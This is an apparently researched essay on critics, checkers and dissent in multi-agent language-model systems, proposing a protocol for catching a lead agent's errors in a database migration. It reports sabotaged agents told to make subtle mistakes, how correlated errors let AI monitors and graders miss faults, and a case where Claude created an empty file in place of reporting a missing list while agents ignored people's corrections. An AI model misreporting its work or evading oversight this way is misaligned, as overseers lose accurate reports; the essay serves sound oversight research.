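A language model will criticise other agents' work when told to, and assigned critics have repaired most of the damage from errors that researchers planted. There is much less evidence that they catch the mistakes a team makes on its own. A critic running on the same model as the agent it checks tends to miss the same things, and a model told to argue one side often stops when the facts favour the other side.

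### Critics against a saboteur

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) published an early test of assigned critics in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They are a different team from the one behind the experienced-clinician experiment. In one of their systems, an analyst, a coder and a tester, all running on the now very old GPT-3.5, wrote short programs to solve 164 problems. The researchers sabotaged the coder either by rewriting its prompt so that it made subtle mistakes on purpose, or by inserting mistakes into its messages before they reached the other agents.

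They then tried two kinds of critic. The Challenger is an extra instruction that makes every existing agent judge whether a message it receives is "safe" or "unsafe" before doing its own work. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message and rewrites any that contains an error. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Critics | No sabotage | Coder's prompt rewritten | Errors inserted into messages |
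|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's summary says the critics recovered up to 96.4% of the errors, but that figure is the share of the lost score that they restored. Rewriting the coder's prompt lowered the team's score by 32.9 percentage points, and the two critics together brought it back up by 31.7.

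The results without sabotage are more relevant to an ordinary team. The agents still failed about 39 problems, and adding both critics solved only about one more. Some may have been too hard for GPT-3.5 under any arrangement, but a planted error is also easier to spot than one the model makes on its own. The model would normally have written the correct line, so another copy can recognise the planted error, but that copy is likely to repeat the model's own mistakes.

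In the same column, the critics did little harm when nobody was sabotaging the work, which is somewhat reassuring about false alarms. However, they had been told to expect a "vicious agent", which most of these tests included but most real teams would not.

Huang and colleagues also tested the critics only with faulty workers. In a separate test on Camel, a system in which one agent instructs another, the score was 25.3% when the instructing agent was faulty and 29.3% when the programming agent was. They noted that the programmer struggled to recognise bad instructions because its role was to follow them. They did not test whether a Challenger or an Inspector would help with a faulty instructor, the case closest to a lead agent that is wrong.

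### Critics with a veto

Some developers give critics the power to block work. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe their own company's financial analysis product. A planner sets the criteria for success before the work begins, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code, and critics check the results against the criteria. If a critic rejects the work, the team has to try again. Writers and critics run on models from different companies, in the hope that the models will have different weaknesses.

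Like a first officer's right to call a go-around, this veto works even if the agent being criticised disagrees. However, the critics check work against an approved plan, so they could miss an error in the plan itself. The product has a separate critic for plans, but the published figures do not show how often it finds anything.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 produced analyses that passed without any critic intervening. Critics of code and charts fixed the problems in 344 of the other 392 (87.8%), and a critic of the final output fixed those in another seven. Users rejected the remaining 41, or 7.9% of all sessions.

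In these figures, every intervention counts as a caught error, which implies that 75% of first drafts were wrong. Nobody measured how often critics rejected sound work. If half of the 351 rescued drafts had been sound, only about 41% of first drafts would have been wrong. Users may also have accepted some analyses that contained errors. A simple program could have found some of the problems that critics caught, such as a missing invoice number.

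In the 392 sessions that needed retries, the retries used 38.6% of the credits charged, adding about 63% to the cost of the first attempts.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also compared the team with a single agent on one task, matching nine invoices against a company's expenses to find a $40 discrepancy. The team got it right in 18 of 20 attempts and the single agent in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). The team also took two to four times as long, so a fairer comparison would give the single agent the same amount of computation. Another test, with critics from the writer's own model family, would show whether using models from different companies made any difference.

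When the researchers asked the single agent to check answers it had got right, it changed three of five to wrong ones. This is a weakness, but it doesn't show that self-checking lowers accuracy overall, because the researchers tested it only on correct answers, which checking could not improve.

### When the facts contradict the role

A system that relies on an assigned critic needs the model to keep to its role. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested whether models do this in a system that scores political statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to criticise each statement, GPT-5.2 had to take a balanced view, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to interpret it charitably. All three received a fact-check. Each model assessed 30 statements five times, and Mistral Large judged which role each assessment reflected.

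The critical texts matched their role 80% of the time, the balanced ones 89% and the charitable ones only 10%. But the charitable agent's prompt also gave the fact-check precedence in all cases, so the agent was partly following instructions when it gave up its role. With a revised prompt that required looking for a valid core in a statement even if the fact-check contradicted it, Claude's rate rose to 39%. In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini's rate was only about 52%, so most of the original gap between the critical and charitable roles disappeared.

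The next table divides those later tests by the factual score that the agent itself gave the statement.

| Agent's factual score | Charitable role kept (Claude) | Critical role kept (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0% | 83% |
| Zero | 51% | 0% (only two runs) |
| Positive | 100% | 0% |

The charitable role collapsed completely on statements with negative scores, and the critical role collapsed just as completely on statements with positive scores. Dietrich concludes that the charitable role is more fragile because the critical role mostly survived negative scores, but those scores favour a critic. For example, mainstream economics supports the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, and Gemini defended this claim in two of five runs when it was assigned to criticise it. Both models abandoned their roles when they judged that the facts were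 against the position they had been assigned. The same agent supplied both the score and the argument, so the two may reflect one judgment.

A critic that drops its objection when it finds the plan sound is bad for a system that needs someone to make the best case for each side, but it could be an advantage for error correction. A critic that objects to every plan gives the lead agent no useful information, like a review unit that warns of war every year. If the critic drops its objections to plans it finds sound, the objections it keeps are informative, but they are only as good as its judgment. If it shares the lead agent's mistake, it will drop its objection to a plan that is wrong.

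### Assigned and authentic dissent among models

In Nemeth's experiments, the same words helped less when people knew the dissenter had been asked to say them. A lead agent may likewise discount a language model's objection if it is labelled as assigned, since labels already affect which workers lead agents consult. A separate question is whether a model objects better when it actually disagrees than when it is told to disagree.

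Researchers can study the second question without deciding whether a model has sincere beliefs. They could ask each worker alone for its answer before it sees the lead agent's plan. A worker whose answer conflicted with the plan would count as an authentic dissenter. An assigned dissenter would be a worker whose answer agreed with the plan but who was prompted to object.

An experiment could collect written objections from both kinds of worker and show each one to a lead agent under two labels, one presenting it as the worker's independent view and the other as an objection the worker was instructed to make. Half of the plans should be sound, so that the researchers could count good plans abandoned as well as bad ones corrected.

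If changing only the label changed the lead agent's decision, models would show an effect like the one Nemeth found. If authentic objections worked better than assigned ones under the same label, the reason would be their content. Dietrich's results suggest that the effect of content could be large, because a worker that agrees with a plan may write a weak objection or end up defending the plan.

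### Why copies miss the same things

Two copies of a model differ only in the text and tools each receives, whereas two people with the same job also bring different memories and habits to it. The copies can therefore make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

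It is harmless for agents to choose the same name, but the same tendency can lead them to make the same mistakes. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions in two large collections. In one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

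Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick those. But tempting answers do not explain why some pairs of models agreed far more than others. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models.

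*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models, after correcting for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. More capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, and the trend was strongest in models trained to follow instructions. If it has continued, today's strongest models would be worse at checking one another than their accuracy suggests, although neither study tested them.

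Shared errors also affect grading, because a model that holds the same wrong belief as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those made by the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. In Goel and colleagues' study, all nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

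### What a second checker is worth

Suppose a lead agent gets 20 of every 100 tasks wrong, and a checker doing the same tasks alone would also get 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker will be wrong on 4 of the lead agent's 20 failures and right on the other 16.

Goel and colleagues build their measure on an older one called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

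Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. In this example, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the mistakes are unrelated, k is 0, and if the two models always fail together, it is 1. When both models have the same error rate e, the share of tasks on which the lead agent is wrong and the checker is right is:

(1 − k) × e × (1 − e)

With k at 0.5, an invented value, this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 tasks in 100. The checker now has the right answer for 8 of the lead agent's 20 failures instead of 16, although its own accuracy has not changed. With k at 0.75, it has only 4.

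Both models are wrong on the other 12 tasks when k is 0.5. If they give different wrong answers, their disagreement at least shows that something needs attention. But if they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as in the first collection that Kim's team studied, about 7 errors per 100 tasks will pass because the models agree. If their mistakes were unrelated and each question had four options, the number would be just over 1.

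Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem. The design effect that researchers use for hospital trials also applies to a panel of checkers. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten checkers have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so averaging their verdicts is about as informative as averaging 1.8 independent ones. Adding more checkers with the same correlation could never raise that figure above two.

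Independence also has a drawback, because a checker whose mistakes are unrelated to the lead agent's will contradict 16 of the lead's correct answers as well as 16 of its wrong ones.

### Different models, evidence or tools

Using a different model is the easiest way to make a checker more independent, but the benefit is limited. In the larger collection that Kim and colleagues studied, two models gave the same wrong answer about 14 percentage points more often if they shared a company and an architecture. Two models of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. A developer who picks the two most accurate models available may get two that make unusually similar mistakes.

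Different evidence can help even when the agents are copies. In the car-plant example, a different model that reads only the workers' reports will see three statements that the plant closed in 2019. A copy of the first model that has to find the closing date itself may come across the photograph from 2021. The copy could still misread the evidence in the same way as the original, so separate evidence protects better against missing or false information than against faulty reasoning.

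In a related Anthropic search for security flaws in software, agents working separately on assigned pieces of code found 21 flaws. Another group of agents used the same model but shared a forum and chose where to look. This group found 266 flaws using about four times as much computation, but missed 9 of the 21. The two methods differed in several ways, so the result shows that copies of a model can complement one another, but not exactly why.

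Tools offer the clearest independence, because a program that runs code is unaffected by the model's beliefs. The three-agent programming system that Huang and colleagues sabotaged ran its code with such a tool. When they inserted errors that broke the rules of the programming language, the system still solved 75.6% of the problems, compared with 76.2% without errors. It solved only 40.9% when the errors left the code valid but made it do the wrong thing. Running a program shows whether it crashes, but someone has to supply a test with a known answer to catch a wrong result.

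Models can also accept a false assurance that a tool would ignore. In one example, agents noticed a bug in some code but overlooked it after someone added a comment saying it had been fixed. A computer skips comments when it runs a program.

### A model that speaks for a junior colleague

Language models can also voice dissent on a person's behalf. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 people in South Korea, who were put into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups used an online chat to discuss business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. Their briefings led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bolder one, and juniors believed the seniors' evaluations would affect their pay.

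Each group made one decision without AI and another with one of two kinds of AI help. In half the groups, GPT-4o posted its own gentle counterarguments after every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell when an objection came from the junior.

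The private channel made juniors feel less safe, although the researchers had expected it to make them feel safer. On a seven-point scale, juniors rated their psychological safety, meaning how free they felt to disagree, at 3.17 with the channel and 4.25 without AI. Their rating of the overall experience fell from 3.79 to 2.92. When the model posted only its own counterarguments, their rating of the experience rose to 4.92, while psychological safety hardly changed.

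Interviews suggest why. Some juniors had hoped the model would get their views taken seriously, but then saw the group ignore those views. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Speaking through the model kept juniors anonymous, but it also removed any weight an objection gains when a colleague is willing to make it openly. The model's own counterarguments carried no such risk for juniors and may have made them feel less alone, as an ally did in Asch's experiments.

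The channel was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the model, then wait for its next turn, and the conversation might have moved on by then. A faster version might have worked better. Juniors typed more when they had the channel, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors tried each kind of help, so all these results are uncertain.

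Groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The options had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of help led to better decisions. One junior who had used the private channel thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, the group might as well decide without the AI.

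## How could these practices be built into an orchestrator-worker system?

Developers could build most of these practices into the software that carries messages between agents, so that raising and answering objections depends less on prompts that tell agents to speak up or listen. Experiments offer some support for several steps of such a protocol, but nobody seems to have tested a complete one.

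### A migration with a false assumption

Suppose an online shop is moving 80,000 customer records from an old database table to a new one. The lead agent assumes that every record has an email address, because the shop's sign-up form asks for one. It tells one worker agent to write a script that copies the records and skips any without an email address, and another to delete the old table once the script has finished. But 1,200 customers ordered by phone and their email fields are empty, so the plan would destroy their records.

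Later agents often fail to repair a bad plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

A protocol for catching such errors could have six rules. They are a proposal, not a description of an existing product.

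1. Each worker records its own judgment before it sees the lead agent's plan.
2. Every report has a field for concerns, with evidence and a proposed check.
3. The lead agent must answer each concern.
4. The software raises an unanswered concern a second time, then sends it to an automatic check or a person.
5. Objections reach the final report unedited.
6. Any worker can halt an action that nobody could undo.

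### A judgment before the plan

The software first gives the worker the user's request, read-only access to the database, and a question: "What could go wrong if we copied this table and deleted the original?" The worker answers, "Some fields may be empty. Count the empty values in every column before copying." The software stores this answer and only then passes on the lead agent's instruction: "Write a script to copy the customer table. Every record has an email address, so make that column required." If the lead agent wrote the first question, that question could contain the same assumption.

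An orchestrator could collect each worker's answer before the workers see one another's, as a chairman collects written preferences before a discussion. The evidence that this helps agents is mixed. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that agents moved towards their peers' answers more than people did, although their initial private answers kept some influence. In Ni and Zou's experiments, seeing its own earlier answer made one small Qwen model far less likely to give in to its peers, but made a Llama model more likely to give in.

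A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the worker to defend its first answer. The software can compare that answer with the worker's later report. If the worker predicted empty values but then reports no concern, the software can ask the worker whether it counted them.

### A field for concerns

While writing the script, the worker counts the empty values and sends this report:

| Field | What the worker writes |
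|---|---|
| Result | "The copying script is ready. I have not run it." |
| Concern | "The plan says every record has an email address, but 1,200 of 80,000 do not. The script would skip them, and deleting the old table would destroy them." |
| Evidence | "I counted the records with an empty email field. The query is attached." |
| Proposed check | "Repeat the count on the live table. If it is not zero, do not delete the old table." |

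The field works like a required callout in a cockpit. The worker must fill it in, even if only with "none", so it has a set moment to speak. The wording gives the problem, the reason and the action, as in the challenge step of graded assertiveness.

There is some evidence that asking for dissent helps. Mansuri and colleagues found that teams gained more from discussion when their instructions told agents not to withhold dissent. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields for everything agents hand to one another, because a blank field shows the receiver that something is missing.

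They also describe a case from 2025 in which several companies' models were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list, and four agents spent four days searching for the contacts. A concerns field might have prompted Claude to report the problem. But the agents kept looking even though people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, so a report alone might not have stopped them.

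The field is for evidence because a query that the lead agent can run again is safer than an argument that merely sounds good. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 models that their peers all agreed on a wrong answer. On a broad test of knowledge, the models gave up a correct answer 22.8% of the time when the peers just stated theirs, 24.9% when the peers added a short reason and 18.6% when they expressed great certainty. Reasons therefore persuaded the models more often than confidence did, even though all of the reasons supported wrong answers.

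### An answer to every concern

The lead agent may answer a concern by changing the plan, running the proposed check, or rejecting the concern with evidence. The next stage can't start until the lead agent has done one of these. Suppose it writes, "Noted. The sign-up form requires an email address, so proceed." The software can't judge this argument, but it can detect that the plan hasn't changed and that the answer includes no new result, so it treats the concern as unanswered. A stricter rule on Flight 173 would have treated the captain's "Okay" the same way.

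The US State Department's Dissent Channel has a similar duty to reply. No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of such a duty on lead agents. In the nearest evidence, reminding lead agents of their duties improved how they handled reports, but many failures remained. The rule also puts the burden on the lead agent because workers mostly hedged when their manager made them revise.

A developer might instead prompt the lead agent to resist bad objections. Hussain and Nielbo found that prompts that helped models keep correct answers also made them reject correct peers. With the strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect on its position, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers under pressure but corrected 15.3 points fewer of their mistakes.

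Asking models to reason step by step improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. The lead agent can't determine by reasoning alone whether a database field is empty. It needs new information, which the proposed check provides.

### A second challenge, then a check

By this time the worker may have stopped running, so the software repeats the concern for it: "This concern is unanswered. The plan would destroy 1,200 records. Change the plan, run the count, or show why the count is wrong." If the second answer is no better, the lead agent loses authority over the decision, as a captain does under the two-challenge rule. The software runs the count, gets 1,200 and returns the plan with that result attached. A person decides questions that no program can settle, such as whether the shop still needs these customers' records.

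No study appears to have tested a second challenge of this kind, but there is evidence on who should do the checking. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) had models summarise debates and check the summaries. When the same model did both jobs, it wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. A stronger checker from the same company rejected 63.3% of the summaries that tried to reconcile irreconcilable positions. A program that counts empty fields does not have this tendency to agree with the lead agent.

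### Objections in the worker's own words

The software copies each concern into the final report, along with the lead agent's answer and the result of any check. The user might read: "Concern: 1,200 records have no email address. Check: confirmed. Change: the new table now accepts records without one." Israel's military review unit had similar protection because it sent its papers straight to decision makers.

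Lead agents are unreliable at passing on caveats, as Xie and colleagues' parliamentary cases showed, and a reminder of their duties only partly helps.

Masłowski and Chudziak found a related problem in 90 simulated debates about how a crisis committee should spend a fixed budget. A model summarised each debate, following a prompt that pushed it towards consensus. In its summaries, the record supported only 29% of sentences for high-conflict debates and 18% for low-conflict ones, so severe disagreement can't be the main cause of the unsupported sentences. After the checking model pointed these out and asked for corrections, the figures rose to 62% and 59%. The system published a summary only if the record supported at least 95% of it. Otherwise it issued a list of the unresolved disagreements, which happened in 75% of high-conflict debates and 60% of low-conflict ones.

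The checking model also produced these scores, so they partly measure how well the summariser learned to satisfy it. The researchers also showed some of the results to 33 people. In a deadlock, people gave the report that admitted disagreement an average trust rating of 3.27 out of 5, compared with 2.45 for the one that invented a compromise. Most participants were students or graduates, and managers who want a decision might react differently.

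### Any worker can halt a deletion

Suppose the earlier steps fail and the script runs as planned. The second worker, whose job is to delete the old table, first compares the two tables and sends "Halt: the new table has 1,200 fewer records than the old one." The software holds the permission to delete and doesn't use it until a check or a person clears the halt.

This copies the first officer's right to call a go-around. Railways go further and let untrained passengers start the process of stopping a train. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how they raise an alarm, which drivers and controllers then validate. It also warns that halting one part of an agent system does not halt the rest, which is a reason to block the deletion itself rather than tell one agent to pause.

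No experiment has given workers this right, but the case for acting early is strong. Mao and colleagues found that once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. They also forced a check before any change to the user's files. The check improved six of eight measures of risk in two software frameworks but worsened six in a third, where the lead agent rarely received a safer response. In one of the frameworks where it helped, the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds. That delay is a reason to reserve the halt for irreversible actions.

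Stopping causes little disruption here because the old table stays in place. It would be disruptive halfway through a change that had taken the shop offline, so the plan needs a point before which stopping is safe.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose a lead agent makes an error in 5 of 100 tasks, and its workers flag 80% of its errors and 10% of its sound plans. They raise 4 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of their concerns are right. In general, if e is the lead agent's error rate, h the share of errors that workers flag and f the share of sound plans they flag:

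share of concerns that are right = eh / (eh + (1 − e)f)

These numbers are invented, but the 30% is close to a measured rate. He and colleagues found that the lone agent was right in 25.5% of two-against-one splits.

The formula implies that workers' concerns become less reliable as the lead agent improves. If the lead agent errs in 20 tasks instead of 5, 67% of concerns are right, but if it errs in only one, 7% are. Adding workers can have the same effect. If four workers each independently flag 80% of errors and 10% of sound plans, at least one will object to 34% of the sound plans. Together they will catch nearly every error, but only about 13% of the plans they flag will be wrong. Copies of one model would share many of their false alarms, so the real effect would be smaller.

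Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the team responds to a concern. Suppose an uncorrected error wastes ten hours of work, replanning takes 30 minutes, and a count takes one minute.

| What the team does | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| Ignores every concern | 50 hours |
| Makes a new plan after every concern | About 17 hours |
| Checks every concern and makes a new plan if it is right | About 12 hours |

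With the check, the time lost to the 9.5 false alarms falls from nearly five hours to less than ten minutes. Most of the remaining lost time comes from the one error that no worker flagged. The check has to be accurate as well as quick. If it missed one real error in ten, the total would rise to about 16 hours, and the team would save little time compared with making a new plan every time.

When a person does the checking, false alarms also use up their attention. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when concerns exceed it. They also suggest planting known errors among the cases to test whether reviewers are still reading carefully.

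### Systems that already borrow from human teams

Mishra, Arvan and Zalake (2025) based *TeamMedAgents* on the "Big Five", a well-known model of human teamwork by Salas, Sims and Burke. They turned six of its components into prompts and procedures for teams of GPT-4o agents answering medical questions, then tested each component separately. The table averages their results over seven benchmarks and leaves out an eighth, MedQA, on which every version scored roughly 86% to 93%.

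| Version | What it adds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | | 65.4% |
| MDAgents, an earlier team system | | 73.8% |
| Leadership | One agent coordinates, and its vote counts one and a half times | 71.1% |
| Closed-loop communication | Receivers confirm what they have understood | 72.5% |
| Team orientation | Agents put the team's accuracy before defending their own answers | 72.9% |
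| Mutual trust | Agents share more with peers that have proved reliable | 73.1% |
| Mutual monitoring | Agents look for errors in one another's answers | 74.2% |
| Shared mental model | Agents work from a common description of the task and the team | 74.4% |
| All six components | | 71.7% |
| TeamMedAgents | A selection of components to suit the question | 74.6% |

All the teams beat the single agent, but the final system scored less than one point higher than MDAgents, which had none of these components. That comparison is rough because five of the seven MDAgents figures come from GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o. Each version answered 50 questions per test in each of three runs, so chance could explain most of the differences between components.

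Mutual monitoring is the component most like a concerns field. Agents grade the errors they find as critical, moderate or minor, and the system tracks whether the team resolves them. Mutual monitoring alone performed about as well as any other single component. All six components together performed worse than most of them did alone, so six sensible rules may not work better than two or three.

The closest thing to official guidance is a report by Reid and colleagues, which the Australian government's industry department published in August 2026. The report is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. Several of its suggestions resemble the proposed rules: agents should answer before they see one another's answers, ask for clarification instead of guessing, and have their final output checked against the user's original request. However, the report gives the authority to stop or roll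 back an action to human reviewers, not worker agents.

The report also recommends prompts that reduce conformity, such as asking an agent to play devil's advocate or to reflect, but it does not mention the drawback that Hussain and Nielbo measured.

None of this work tests a CRM challenge device among agents, and other projects that sound more relevant don't either. *The AI Pilot in Command*, an essay by an aviation writer, proposes that people who use several agents should see themselves as captains and have the agents question them, but it reports no experiment. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) has a model play the monitoring pilot in a simulated cockpit, and its main score is how often the model completes emergency procedures without breaking safety limits.

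*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) had agents play the control-room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and reported that the agents reproduced the crews' suppressed communication. But the agents' prompts included how readily each person deferred to authority, and a hidden moderator corrected agents that raised the alarm or recovered too early. The simulation therefore can't show whether agents would have kept quiet without those prompts and corrections.

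### An experiment to test the protocol

A fair test would use matched pairs of tasks in which the lead agent starts with the same plan, but the data contradict it in only one. For the migration, one database would have 1,200 empty email fields and the other none. A team that always objected or always went along could not do well on both tasks.

Each task would go to an ordinary team, a team with the full protocol and a team whose lead agent gets a neutral request to look again. The neutral request controls for the possibility that a model changes its answer simply because it was asked twice. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) used a similar control in a study of audit judgments, a message that thanked the agent and asked it to confirm or revise its assessment. If the neutral request improved results as much as the protocol did, the workers' concerns would not explain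 the improvement. Further versions of the protocol could drop one rule at a time. The same models should fill the same roles throughout, as they did in Agachan and colleagues' comparison of teams with and without a powerful manager.

The researchers would measure noticing, voicing and heeding separately. To find out what a worker had noticed without influencing it, they could copy its context just before it reported and privately ask the copy whether the plan was sound. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) used a similar private question, in a separate context, to record agents' views before a group discussion. If the copy identified the problem but the worker reported "none", the worker would have failed at voicing.

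The final score should be computed from the database, based on whether all 80,000 records survived and whether a sound migration went ahead. A language model that grades written reports could mistake an objection for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents this problem. Such a judge could easily penalize a worker for quoting the lead agent's false claim in order to correct it.

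If the protocol raised the share of errors corrected from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 97 faulty plans for each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting harm to sound plans would take more runs. If the share of sound plans that teams wrongly abandoned rose from 2% to 5%, the researchers would need nearly 600 sound plans for each kind of team, so they would have to add many to the matched pairs. In total, comparing the ordinary team with the full protocol would take about 1,400 runs. Agachan and colleagues paid about $48 for 86 runs. At that rate, the comparison would cost less than $800, though longer tasks would cost more.

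Planted errors are easier to catch than errors a model makes itself, so a second round should use plans that lead agents wrote themselves, with experts identifying the faulty ones afterwards. Developers would have little reason to use the protocol if it worked only on planted errors.
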